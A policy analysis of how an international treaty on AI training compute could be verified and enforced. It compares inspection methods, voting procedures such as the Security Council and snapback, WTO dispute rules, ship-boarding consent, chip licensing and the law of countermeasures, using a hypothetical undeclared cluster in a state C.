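The first sign of a hidden data centre may well come from a spy agency. Intelligence is valuable mainly because it helps inspectors decide where to look. If an agency could narrow the 1,000 sites to 20, including 5 with violations, about 86% of the alarms from a single test with the error rates above would be genuine.

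Under the test-ban treaty, a country can base an inspection request on data from the treaty's own monitoring network, on technical information from national technical means such as satellites, or on both. An informant's report alone doesn't seem to qualify. The same restriction would be a serious weakness in a compute treaty, since informants are likely to be the best source on smaller sites. The draft by Scher and colleagues accepts any credible information and includes protection and asylum for whistleblowers. As precedents, it mentions that the IAEA used member states' intelligence on undeclared enrichment in Iran and when it sought a special inspection in North Korea.

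But intelligence is hard for others to check. The agency that supplies it may be mistaken, or may pass on only what incriminates a rival. It may also refuse to explain how it knows, because the answer could expose a source. By convention, a government needs permission from the service that provided a secret before passing it on. The accused may then be unable to answer the evidence against it.

The draft makes this problem worse by requiring the Coalition Technical Body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. If the Japanese government reported a hidden site in China, the Chinese government would get the report too and might work out who supplied the information. The draft also promises to conceal whistleblowers' identities unless disclosure is strictly necessary, but it doesn't explain how the technical body could do both. Sources in the United States and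 China, the two countries that matter most, would therefore have good reason not to report violations.

The safest arrangement is probably to use intelligence to open an inquiry or justify a visit, but to base the verdict on what inspectors have confirmed themselves. The accused could then examine the evidence against it, and the agency would seldom have to reveal its source. If inspectors couldn't get in, the council could still find that the accused had breached its duty to give access.

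### Why more assurance exposes more secrets

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspecting suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, observes that these numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept, rather than a technical calculation. The two governments also disagreed about other things, and the treaty they signed later that year didn't ban underground tests.

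Daley, a professor and chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, expects a similar dispute over compute. He considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a set size. To confirm that a run stayed within the rules, an inspector might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what they are running. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites serve its military. A government that fears this will restrict inspectors' access, which makes its rival less certain that the government is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country can then use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which would expose even more.

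Daley concludes that better monitoring technology can make an agreement harder to reach. AI tools that find violations can also extract secrets from harmless-looking records, including records that a rival stores today and analyses years later with better tools.

He also warns that opponents can exploit real technical doubts. A country can muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Critics of a test ban stressed that this was possible, while supporters stressed that it was difficult. The science didn't determine which risk was acceptable. On AI, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) published an argument that Beijing favours arms control because it intends to cheat while the United States obeys the law. An increase from three inspections to seven won't satisfy anyone who is certain of this. Daley's cycle matters more for undecided officials, since evidence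 can still change their minds.

He acknowledges that his argument assumes both governments would gain from some monitoring. A government that expects a lasting advantage from reaching advanced AI first has a reason to refuse even a check that reveals no secrets.

### Checks that reveal less

The way out of this cycle is a check that reveals only the answer to one question. Arms inspectors have used such a check before. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. The paper cautions that no comparable measurement can predict whether an AI system will cause harm. Compute rules are easier to check because they concern quantities such as chips and FLOP.

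*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a check of this type for declared data centres. Inspectors would record a hash of all the data entering and leaving, and the time. A hash is a short code computed from data, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the data from it. If inspectors later questioned a week's activity, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched that week's hashes. Traffic that it couldn't explain would point to undeclared work. Someone would still have to check the operator's demonstration, and code or data could leak during that check.

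Reading a site's power meter would reveal less but also prove less. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains that the energy used by hidden calculations depends on their number format and data, which a cheating operator can choose and inspectors can't learn from the meter. Inspectors could reduce the uncertainty by repeating the declared work on their own machines, but they would then have to see that work, which is Daley's trade-off on a small scale. Energy use also varies with the chip, its firmware and its cooling, so their readings might still differ from the site's.

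Harack and colleagues think workable compromises are likely for most of the agreements they studied. For military sites, they suggest hardware that would let inspectors monitor chips without learning exactly where they are. Daley is more cautious. He wants any system to let the inspected state check what inspectors collected and kept, but he calls it a conjecture that this could work against a determined government. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks. The results are encouraging, but the research did not test the methods against a national intelligence service.

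These checks also can't help with an undeclared site, since its operator won't install the equipment. Inspectors would have to enter the site, but they could count unregistered chips without seeing any code, and the operator could switch off the screens before they enter. Inspections for undeclared hardware are therefore the easiest place to start.

Governments could begin testing such inspections before they negotiate a treaty. The scientists who developed the test-ban monitoring system spent two decades on joint experiments, some of them long before governments agreed on the ban. Daley accepts that two decades would be too long for AI. He proposes short rounds of tests, perhaps unofficial at first, in which chip makers, cloud companies and independent scientists would measure what each method detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning.

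## How would action be authorised in each case?

Suppose inspectors confirm that a banned training run is under way on the 2,000 undeclared chips in the hypothetical state C. Someone still has to authorise a response, such as a shutdown or a halt to chip supplies. States can do this in advance, by agreeing in the treaty what consequence a particular breach will have, or they can vote on a response after a breach.

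### Permission in advance or case by case

The main advantage of advance permission is speed. If evidence of the 15-day run to 10^24 FLOP arrives on day ten, a council has five days to meet, argue and vote. If the treaty already required C to switch off any undeclared cluster, officials could spend those five days carrying out the shutdown.

Automatic consequences should also be a stronger deterrent. If inspectors caught 60% of banned runs and a council approved action in half of those cases, a developer would face a 30% chance of any consequence. With automatic consequences, the chance would be 60%. A council would have to double the penalty to match that deterrent effect.

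That comparison assumes the council's refusals are unrelated to guilt. A careful council would mostly refuse to act against innocent operators, and this is the best reason to keep a vote. A fixed rule treats a university that forgot to register 20 chips the same as a laboratory that hid 20,000. Drafters can write exceptions, but they can't foresee every case, and developers will learn to stay just outside the rule.

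Governments also find it easier to join a treaty if they keep a say in each case. If they give permission in advance, they have to argue over it during the treaty negotiations, which can last for years. Bernabei and colleagues count seven years from the first US proposal for international control of nuclear material, in 1946, to the speech that started serious talks on the IAEA, and another four before the agency's statute took effect.

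### The UN Security Council

The Security Council decides case by case. Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter lets it order measures that all UN members must carry out, from trade restrictions under Article 41 to military force under Article 42. The Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, as the United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace* explains. The Charter doesn't define a threat to the peace, and in 2014 the Council applied the term to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The Council could presumably also apply it to a dangerous training run, even if C had never signed a treaty on compute.

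Article 2(7) of the Charter keeps the UN out of essentially domestic matters, but it makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. That exception would apply even if C argued that a data centre on its own soil is a domestic matter.

A Security Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. When they agree, the Council can move quickly. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions five days later. That agreement didn't last, and in March 2024 a Russian veto ended 14 years of expert monitoring of the sanctions (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of*, 2026).

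If the Council moved as fast as it did in 2006, it would be just too late to stop the shorter run in C. If the evidence arrived on day ten, a resolution would pass on day 15, as the run reached 10^24 FLOP, and C would still have to carry it out. A run to 10^25 FLOP would have about 131 days left at that point. Article 40 allows the Council to call for a pause as a provisional measure before it decides on anything stronger. But a binding demand for a pause needs the same nine votes, and a single permanent member that sympathised with C or the developer could veto it.

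Anyone the Council penalises by mistake has few remedies, since no court has a general power to overturn its decisions. In October 2001 one of its committees put the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi on a list of people whose assets all states had to freeze. He sued in Europe, and in September 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the EU law that froze his assets, largely because he had no chance to answer the evidence against him. The UN committee kept him on its list until 2012. The Council now has an ombudsperson who reviews requests to leave that list, but most of its other sanctions lists have a weaker procedure.

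### A vote in reverse: Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way around the veto. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Security Council lifted its earlier sanctions in resolution 2231. Western governments expected that Russia or China might veto any attempt to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, so the resolution made their return the default response to a complaint. According to the text quoted in The Procedure of the UN Security Council's *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, any participant could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote on a draft that would keep the sanctions lifted. If the draft failed, the old sanctions returned.

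Under the snapback procedure, sanctions relief would continue only if nine members voted for it and no permanent member voted against. Any permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing continued relief, but none could use a veto to keep the relief in place.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the process in August 2025. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* reports that on 19 September the draft resolution to continue sanctions relief received four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions. A later proposal to extend the deal failed by the same numbers, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. The reversed vote changed the outcome, because in an ordinary vote the nine countries would have had just enough votes to impose new sanctions, but Russia and China would almost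 certainly have vetoed them.

Under this procedure, the accuser decides whether there has been a breach. Britain's representative told the Council that a notification by one participant was enough, and nothing in the procedure requires a neutral body to confirm the breach. Opponents therefore dispute whether the procedure has been validly triggered. When the United States tried to use it in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, 13 of the 15 Council members denied that it was still a participant. According to a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025), an accuser must first refer the matter to the deal's own dispute procedure. That stage can take 35 days, which would bring the total to 65 days.

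#### What happened after the sanctions returned

Russia and China don't accept that the sanctions are back. In July 2026 both told the Council that resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025, while Britain, France and the United States said it was still in force. The transcript, the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*, shows that Russia tried to stop the meeting. It lost the vote 11 to 2 and could not block the meeting alone, because permanent members have no veto over procedure.

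Russia and China have other ways to obstruct the sanctions. The committee that should oversee them hadn't met in the year since its return, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. The National reports that the committee has no chair, because Council members haven't agreed on who should lead the Council's committees in 2026, and that Russia and China rejected eight candidates for its panel of experts. On 17 September 2026 the two countries vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 members voted for it.

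Britain's ambassador pointed out that this veto left the sanctions in force. But permanent members now give companies opposite accounts of the law, and no UN panel checks which account each company follows. France has said it will look at how to enforce the sanctions. The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* mentions one option, a monitoring team of willing states like the one that replaced the North Korea panel.

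The IAEA has had less trouble reaching its part of the decision. On 9 September 2026 its board, where no member has a veto, voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the Security Council for breaking its safeguards obligations. Even a finding with broad support can lead to no action if it goes to a body where a single opponent can block it.

#### A reversed vote for compute

A compute treaty could copy the mechanism. Members would approve a set of measures when they joined and suspend them for every state in good standing. A notification would reinstate them. For C, a 30-day period starting on day 10 would end on day 40, 25 days after the shorter run finished but with 106 days of the longer one left. A preliminary stage of 35 days would delay the decision to day 75, with 71 days left.

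Drafters could cut the period to three days, but the same clause would also have to name the monitoring staff, their budget and the person in charge. Otherwise an opponent who couldn't stop the measures could still prevent anyone from overseeing them.

Sanctions restored by mistake would be hard to lift, because that takes an ordinary resolution, which the accuser can veto if it is a permanent member. Resolution 2231 does protect some third parties, since the restored sanctions don't apply retroactively to contracts that companies signed in keeping with the deal. A similar clause could protect a cloud customer that rented chips in C before the dispute began.

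### Trade retaliation at the WTO

The World Trade Organization (WTO) also requires a vote to block action rather than to approve it, but only after a neutral panel has heard both sides. Under its Dispute Settlement Understanding, members adopt a panel's report unless all of them agree to reject it or one of the parties appeals. If the losing country then fails to comply, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually with higher tariffs. The members grant it unless they all agree to refuse, a rule known as reverse consensus. Permission is almost automatic, because refusing it would require the winner to vote against its own request. Under the trade rules before 1995, the losing country could block the decision.

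The panel therefore makes the decision in practice, and the vote confirms it. The Understanding also limits retaliation to an amount equivalent to the harm, and arbitrators calculate that amount if the parties disagree.

The dispute over European subsidies to Airbus shows how this works and how long it takes. The United States complained in October 2004. In October 2019, after 15 years of proceedings, the WTO's members took a single meeting to authorise the United States to impose countermeasures on up to about $7.5 billion of trade a year. Even the official timetable allows nine months for a panel case, or 12 with an appeal, and the losing country may then get up to 15 months to comply.

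This process takes roughly two years, which is too slow for either run in C. The limit on retaliation would also be hard to apply, because economists can estimate how a subsidy affects sales, but there is no obvious way to put a price on a training run that hasn't hurt anyone yet. A compute treaty would need its own table of penalties and a panel that reports within days.

#### When appeals stopped

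Losing parties can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which should have seven members and needs three to hear a case. The WTO appoints them by ordinary consensus. The United States began blocking appointments in 2017, complaining that the body had exceeded its authority, and since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear new cases. A losing country can still file an appeal, and the WTO can't adopt the panel's report until the appeal is over. Indonesia filed such an appeal in December 2022, after a panel ruled against its ban on nickel ore exports.

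After the WTO's appeals procedure stopped working, the European Union, China and some other members agreed in 2020 to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but the arrangement binds only those who join. In 2021 the EU, which had been one of the strongest supporters of the shared procedure, also changed its own law so that it could retaliate without WTO permission against a country that files an appeal that can't be heard.

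The WTO and the Iran sanctions had the same weakness, because states removed the veto from the main decision but kept it for appointments, and opponents used it there. The statute of the International Court of Justice has a simple partial remedy, which is that judges stay in office until their seats are filled. A compute treaty could apply that rule to its panels, inspectors and committee chairs.

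### Consent by silence at sea

On the high seas, normally only the state whose flag a ship flies has authority over it, much as C has authority over a data centre in C. Since 2004 the United States has signed agreements with several large flag states that let it search ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction or related material. Under the agreement with Liberia, US officials ask for permission to board. Liberia may grant it, search the ship itself, take part in a joint search or refuse. If it doesn't reply within two hours of acknowledging the request, the United States may treat its silence as consent. The agreement with the Marshall Islands allows four hours.

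Even after consenting to a search, Liberia keeps the primary right to deal with the ship, its cargo and its crew, so the United States needs further permission to seize anything.

Governments rarely publicise these requests. One known request concerned the *Light*, a Belize-flagged ship that the United States suspected of carrying missile technology from North Korea to Myanmar. A US destroyer caught up with it in May 2011. Belize had given permission for a search, but the crew refused to let the Americans aboard. The destroyer followed the ship rather than board it by force, and a few days later the *Light* turned back towards North Korea. Belize's consent removed the legal obstacle, but the United States still had to decide whether a search was worth using force.

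If C had signed a similar agreement for data centres, it would keep an office open day and night to answer requests. If a request arrived at noon on day ten, C would either answer by two that afternoon or be taken to have given permission, leaving 118 of the remaining 120 hours. All of the voting procedures are much slower.

C could still refuse. The arrangement would work best with a government that is slow or understaffed, or that doesn't mind an inspection but would rather not be seen ordering one against a large investor. The treaty could also penalise refusal, for example by having exporters suspend chip shipments to C until it let inspectors in. This would fit Belfield's proposal to make the supply of new chips conditional on safeguards.

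In the ship agreements, the two-hour period starts when the flag state acknowledges the request, so a government could gain time by not acknowledging it. For data centres, the period should start when the request is sent. It should also be longer, because a data centre can't move away as a ship can. With a 15-day run, C could have 12 or even 24 hours to look at the evidence, which would make it more likely to sign.

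### Emergency powers that lapse

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires consensus between the United States and China on its Executive Council, and lets either country veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body. But if waiting would create a security risk, the technical body's director-general can immediately change the limits on training compute, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, and any council member can veto that approval.

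It isn't clear whether a member could use its general veto over the technical body before the 30 days are up. If so, either Washington or Beijing could end the emergency power early by objecting. The treaty should specify whether the veto applies during that period.

Under a similar power in American drug law, the Drug Enforcement Administration can ban a new substance temporarily while the normal procedure runs. In February 2018 it banned a whole class of chemicals related to fentanyl this way, because makers kept altering the molecule to stay outside the law. The order was due to lapse after two years, but Congress extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in July 2025. Temporary limits on compute might last just as long if both council members found them useful, but the veto would make each extension harder to get.

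The emergency power changes the rules for everyone, so it would help with a different problem in C. Suppose the developer has approval for a 13-day run of about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the ban. The director-general then learns that a new training method makes models of that size dangerous and lowers the limit to 5 × 10^23. The run would now have to stop after about a week. But the developer could save its progress and, if either great power refused to extend the change after 30 days, ask to continue.

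For a run that is already illegal, the draft has a simpler rule that needs no vote. A member that discovers such a run must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the technical body's approval. The rule authorises the halt in advance, but it depends on C being willing to act.

If C isn't willing, another member can use the dispute procedure in Article XI. C must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. After that the Executive Council can ask the technical body for documents, hold closed technical sessions and decide whether C broke the treaty. If it decides that C did, it may impose extra monitoring, make C give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend that members take protective action. Scher and colleagues hope that deadlines of hours and days will persuade members to wait for a ruling before they act alone. But the council has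 no deadline for the ruling, so a worried government can't know how long it would have to wait.

#### A majority instead of a veto

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, has the same emergency power but a different council. Five of its 15 seats go to the permanent members of the Security Council and the other ten to elected states. Members try for 24 hours to reach consensus on whether to approve an emergency change. If they fail, they decide by a majority of those present and voting. A meeting needs only ten members, so as few as six states could keep a lower training limit in force even if the United States and China both objected.

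That removes the risk of deadlock, but neither country would probably sign. Scher and colleagues accept that risk in their draft in order to get both to join.

Under the related draft, a training run counts as approved if the treaty's agency doesn't answer the application within 30 days, unless the agency gives notice that it needs more time. A slow answer therefore helps the developer, whereas under the ship agreements it helps the inspector. Helping the inspector seems safer for risky activities, although it would let an overworked agency delay harmless research.

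### Who can block a decision, and for how long?

The table again assumes that evidence arrives on day ten of the run.

| Model | Who can block action | Time to a decision | Run to 10^24 | Run to 10^25 | Remedy if the finding was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Any permanent member, or seven members who withhold their votes | Five days after North Korea's 2006 test; often much longer | Too late | In time, if nobody vetoes | The Council can lift the measure; limited review for people on some lists |
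| Reversed vote | Nine members together, if no permanent member objects | 30 days, or 65 with a dispute stage | Too late | In time | A new resolution, which the accuser may be able to veto |
| WTO | All members together; since December 2019, also the loser, by appealing | About two years on paper; 15 in the Airbus case | Too late | Too late | Arbitration on appeal if both sides accept it; no payment for past losses |
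| Ship-boarding agreement | The flag state, by refusing in time | Two to four hours | In time | In time | Compensation if the suspicion was unfounded |
| Emergency change in the draft treaty | The United States or China, at the latest after 30 days | Immediate for a change of limits; no deadline for a ruling on a breach | In time for a change of limits | In time, but may lapse before the run ends | The change lapses; no rule on compensation |

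None of the voting procedures would reliably stop the shorter run. If states want to ban training above 10^24 FLOP, someone will need the power to pause a suspicious run before any council meets. That could be the host state, an inspector the host has already agreed to admit, or an official such as the director-general. With a limit at 10^25 FLOP, a council that deliberated for a month could act in time if no member had a veto or if its members broadly agreed.

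### Appeal, review and compensation

The harder a measure is to undo, the more review it needs before it takes effect. Pausing the cluster in C does limited damage, because developers regularly save snapshots of a model and can resume from the last one. Assuming chips like these rent for $2.50 an hour each, 2,000 of them earn $120,000 a day, so a wrongful five-day pause would cost the firm in B about $600,000 and a 30-day pause about $3.6 million. The chips would cost about $62 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, so wrongly seizing or destroying them would do about a hundred times as much damage as the five-day pause.

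It is therefore reasonable to authorise short pauses in advance, on fairly weak evidence, but to require a vote before anyone seizes hardware or imposes sanctions. The rental price may understate the harm of a pause, though. A company that releases its model a month after a competitor could lose customers for good, and a rival government could order repeated pauses to cause such losses. A treaty could limit how often officials may pause the same site and end each pause automatically unless a panel confirms it.

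An operator shouldn't be able to restart a paused training run during an appeal. At the WTO, an appeal suspends the ruling, and if an appeal also lifted a pause on training, every operator would appeal and finish training before the hearing. Because the pause would continue, reviewers would have to work quickly, and the treaty would have to specify what happens to the pause when there are no reviewers. Either rule would give some governments a reason to block appointments: those that opposed enforcement if the pause ended, and those that favoured it if the pause continued. Keeping reviewers in office until someone replaces them reduces this incentive for both groups.

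Most of these procedures are also open only to states. The firm in B and the developer in A couldn't bring a case at the WTO or under Article XI of the draft treaty, so they would have to persuade their governments to bring one. Kadi turned to European courts because the UN offered him no real hearing, and his success undid part of a measure meant to apply everywhere. A compute treaty that gave companies no hearing would invite similar lawsuits, and a court in B might cancel the order that cut off the customer. The EU's AI Act avoids this by letting a developer answer the preliminary findings and then go to court.

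The clearest rules on compensation come from the law of the sea. Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows a warship to board a foreign ship on suspicion in some cases. If the suspicion proves unfounded, and the ship did nothing to justify it, the owner must be compensated for any loss. A 2005 protocol on crimes at sea has a similar rule for searches that the flag state has consented to.

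If the accusing state always had to pay for mistaken action against a data centre, it would check its evidence more carefully, but a small country with a well-founded suspicion might keep quiet to avoid the risk. The treaty body could cover honest mistakes and charge the accuser only when the accuser knew, or should have known, that its evidence was poor.

The condition about the ship's own conduct would matter in the hypothetical case. Suppose inspectors paused the cluster and then found that the run was too small to break any limit. The firm in B would have a weak claim to compensation, because its failure to declare the chips gave inspectors a reason to suspect it. The developer in A may not have known that the chips were undeclared. It could reasonably claim for the lost days, either from the treaty body or from the firm that rented it the chips.

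## What measures could follow, and who would carry them out?

Once a joint body has authorised action against the cluster in C, the possible measures range from a pause that costs the operator a few days' rent to a military strike. No single actor controls all of them. The table lists them roughly from mildest to harshest.

| Measure | Who can act | Law they need | Speed | Harm to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
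| Order to pause the run | C's regulator, or inspectors C has admitted | A power to halt training on suspicion | Hours | Small, unless other customers share the cluster |
| Loss of approval | The authority that licensed the operator or the run | A licensing law with a power to suspend | Days | Small to moderate: lawful customers may lose service |
| Fine | A, or any state where the developer has assets | A statute that sets penalties | Months or years | Small |
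| Withdrawal of cloud service | The firm in B | An order under B's law, or a clause in the contract | Hours | Moderate if the customer also serves the public |
| Halt to chips and spare parts | Exporting states | Export controls | Days to impose, years to take full effect | Moderate: C's other data centres can't expand or make repairs |
| Trade and financial sanctions | C's trading partners, or all UN members if the Security Council orders it | Sanctions laws, and sometimes a legal excuse for breaking a treaty | Weeks to impose, often years to work | Large |
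| Force | Armed forces | Security Council authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence | Hours or days after a decision | Potentially very large |

### Which measures would stop the run?

Governments usually start with mild measures and move to harsher ones if those fail. If a run takes 15 days, a pause order or the withdrawal of cloud service could stop it in time, and so could force. The measures in between mostly punish the developer or weaken C's data centres later.

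A pause order needs a law that lets an official act before any hearing. The EU's AI Act has no express power of this kind, although the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model already on the market. Withdrawing approval is useful against operators with other licensed sites to protect, but it can't be used against an undeclared cluster, which was never approved.

Fines work on companies that have assets to lose. Renting the cluster for the whole run would cost about $1.8 million at $2.50 per chip-hour, and the EU could fine even a small developer up to €15 million. But a shell company with no assets could leave the fine unpaid.

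Cloud companies already suspend customers who break their terms, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates suspension as deployable now. It can also cause trouble between states. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft owns 49%, days after the EU sanctioned it. India doesn't recognise those sanctions. Staff lost their email, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara had gone to court in Delhi. Suspension fails if the developer owns its chips or can quickly find another provider.

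Cutting off spare parts would barely affect a short training run. Meta reported 220 interruptions from faulty chips and chip memory during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, the cluster in C would have about seven such faults in 15 days and about 180 in a year, and some of the affected chips might need only a restart.

Broad sanctions are slow too, and they affect people with no connection to the data centre. After the UN embargo on Iraq in the 1990s caused civilians severe hardship, the Security Council turned towards sanctions on named people and companies. For compute, that would mean freezing the assets of the developer, the firm in B and their owners.

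So if C won't order a pause and B won't order its firm to cut off the customer, other states have few options besides force and measures that take effect too late.

### Chips that need a licence

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes to fill this gap with offline licensing, which allows each chip a limited number of operations. Once the chip has used them up, it automatically stops or slows down sharply until the operator obtains a new licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a version in which performance falls to 1%.

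To renew a licence, the chip generates a random number and the operator sends it to the licensing authority. The authority signs that number and a new allowance with a secret key. The chip checks the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer has built into the chip's circuits. Because the number is new each time, an operator can't reuse an old licence or copy one from another chip. The licence can arrive on a memory stick, so the method also works at sites with no internet connection.

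The size of the allowance determines whether a refusal comes in time. Suppose each chip in C receives an allowance of about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, enough for a week at 40% of peak speed. If evidence arrives on day 10, the authority can refuse the renewal due on day 14, when the run to 10^24 FLOP is 96% complete. With daily licences, the chips would stop by day 11, when the run is about 75% complete, but with monthly licences the run would finish.

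A fixed cap would go further by having the hardware block any training run above a set total. But a chip normally has information only about its own share of the work. Each of the 2,000 chips would perform 5 × 10^20 FLOP in the banned run, about as much as in two weeks of running a chatbot at the same speed. A developer could also spread the work over more chips to keep each one below its cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore describe a system of receipts, in which a secure processor beside each chip records how much computation went into a result and sends that record along with the result. Adding up the receipts gives the total for the finished model.

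Model locking is another possible measure, in which chips encrypt the model during training so that it runs on other chips only with a key from an oversight body. This would help when enforcement comes too late, because a stolen or smuggled copy would be useless without the key. It wouldn't stop the developer from misusing the model on its own authorised chips.

#### What exists now

Intel already sells server processors with features that customers can pay to activate later, so licensing is commercially familiar. Licensing secure enough for a treaty is not yet available. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that manufacturers could add licensing to existing chips through a firmware update within a year, but rate its resistance to tampering as low. Secure processors for caps and receipts would take several years of research.

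*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design with 10,000 small locks spread across a chip, each controlling a piece of essential logic. Together the locks would take up less than 1% of an H100, and an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. The design has not been built.

Existing chips are harder to license because, as Scher and colleagues point out, their owners could decline a firmware update. If the firm in B bought its 2,000 chips before the scheme began, they would probably keep running without a licence. Licensing is therefore a measure for future breaches, and it depends on a register of the older chips that remain.

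### Who would hold the keys?

Whoever signs the licences, whether a national regulator, a treaty body or a group of governments, can stop the chips by refusing to sign. If five governments share control and all must sign, any one of them can shut down a data centre, but if three signatures are enough, three governments have to refuse. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes shared control as speculative, since nobody has built a prototype or decided what happens when a government doesn't answer. If silence counts as refusal, a cyberattack on the licensing office could disable AI systems in hospitals and banks, whereas if it counts as consent, the authority has to act before every deadline to stop a banned run.

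According to the same study, the main objection to remote disablement is political, because few states would accept that much foreign leverage over their economies. A government with a key might use it in a tariff dispute or a war. This fear already affects the chip trade. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, after US lawmakers proposed location tracking for exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no kill switches.

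Someone who stole a key could forge licences for a banned cluster. Longer licences would give C more time to appeal against an unfair refusal, but would also give a developer more time to finish.

Scher and colleagues mention that the United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters, so that if one left the treaty, the other could permanently shut off its chips. They leave this idea out of their draft. Mutual switches might reassure both governments in normal times, but in a crisis each would have a reason to use its switch before the other did. Licences that several parties must renew seem safer, because a refusal takes effect only when the current licence expires.

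### When may states break their own promises?

Many measures need no special justification. A state may refuse visas or stop selling chips if no treaty forbids it. International lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion. Other measures would normally be illegal, such as freezing the assets of C's government or suspending trade that an agreement guarantees. States may take these only in response to another state's breach, and they are then called countermeasures.

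The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles aren't a treaty, but courts often rely on them. Applied to C, the main conditions are these:

- C itself must have broken an obligation. An illegal run by a private developer counts only if C failed in a duty of its own, such as a duty to stop it.
- The aim must be to make C comply or repair the harm, not to punish it.
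- The other state must first call on C to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights.
- The measure must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible.
- It may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.
- It must end once C has met its obligations.

A temporary freeze of C's assets could meet these conditions, but destroying the chips would not. The freeze could continue after the run ended if C still had to secure the model. A state that acts on a mistaken finding is itself responsible for a breach, which is another reason to have a neutral body establish the facts. If C never joined the treaty, it probably hasn't breached anything, and other states are limited to retorsion (unfriendly but lawful acts) unless the Security Council acts.

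#### Who counts as injured?

Under the 2001 articles, an injured state may take countermeasures. It isn't obvious that any state is injured when a developer in C trains a model that hasn't yet harmed anyone. Article 48 lets states that are not injured demand compliance with a duty that protects a collective interest. But Article 54 leaves open whether they may also take countermeasures, because the Commission found too little state practice to settle the question.

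Supporters of countermeasures by states that were not themselves injured argue that otherwise no one could enforce duties owed to everyone. They can point to the European ban on Yugoslav flights in 1998, imposed in response to the repression in Kosovo even though Britain, France and Germany had aviation agreements with Yugoslavia. Some lawyers also defend the 2022 freeze of Russia's central bank reserves as a countermeasure of this kind. Opponents fear that powerful states would appoint themselves as enforcers. Even close allies disagree. In 2019 Estonia said states may take countermeasures to support the victim of a cyberattack, while France said they may not.

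A compute treaty might avoid the dispute. Under Article 42, every party to a treaty counts as injured if a breach radically changes the position of all the others, and the Commission gave disarmament treaties as an example. A ban on large training runs is similar, because each member refrains only if the others do. A missed registration would rarely have that effect. Drafters could remove the doubt by listing which breaches injure every member and which measures each member may then take.

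### Protective actions in the draft treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes beyond countermeasures. Article XII lets a single member use sabotage or military force without a prior vote, including against states that never joined the treaty. The conditions on using these measures serve as the safeguards.

A member may act only if it has credible evidence of activities "aimed at developing or deploying" superintelligence in violation of the treaty. Its response must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, it should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish the action's purpose, targets and conditions for stopping as soon as security permits. It may not use the action to take territory or change a government, and it must stop once the threat has ended. The other members promise not to retaliate.

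These conditions would make Article XII hard to use against the cluster in C. The run breaks the draft's training limit, but it is smaller than the runs behind some existing models. An accuser would have to show that the developer was trying to build superintelligence rather than something like a translation system. Review is weaker than the conditions suggest, because the United States and China could each veto a ruling against itself.

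The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and says that the speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. But Article 51 permits self-defence against an armed attack, and a training run is not one. Some states accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but imminence would be difficult to prove when the model doesn't exist yet. Members might argue that they consented to such actions by joining, although the Charter prevails over other treaties. Non-members have not consented, so Article XII offers the coalition's political support for action against them but no new legal right.

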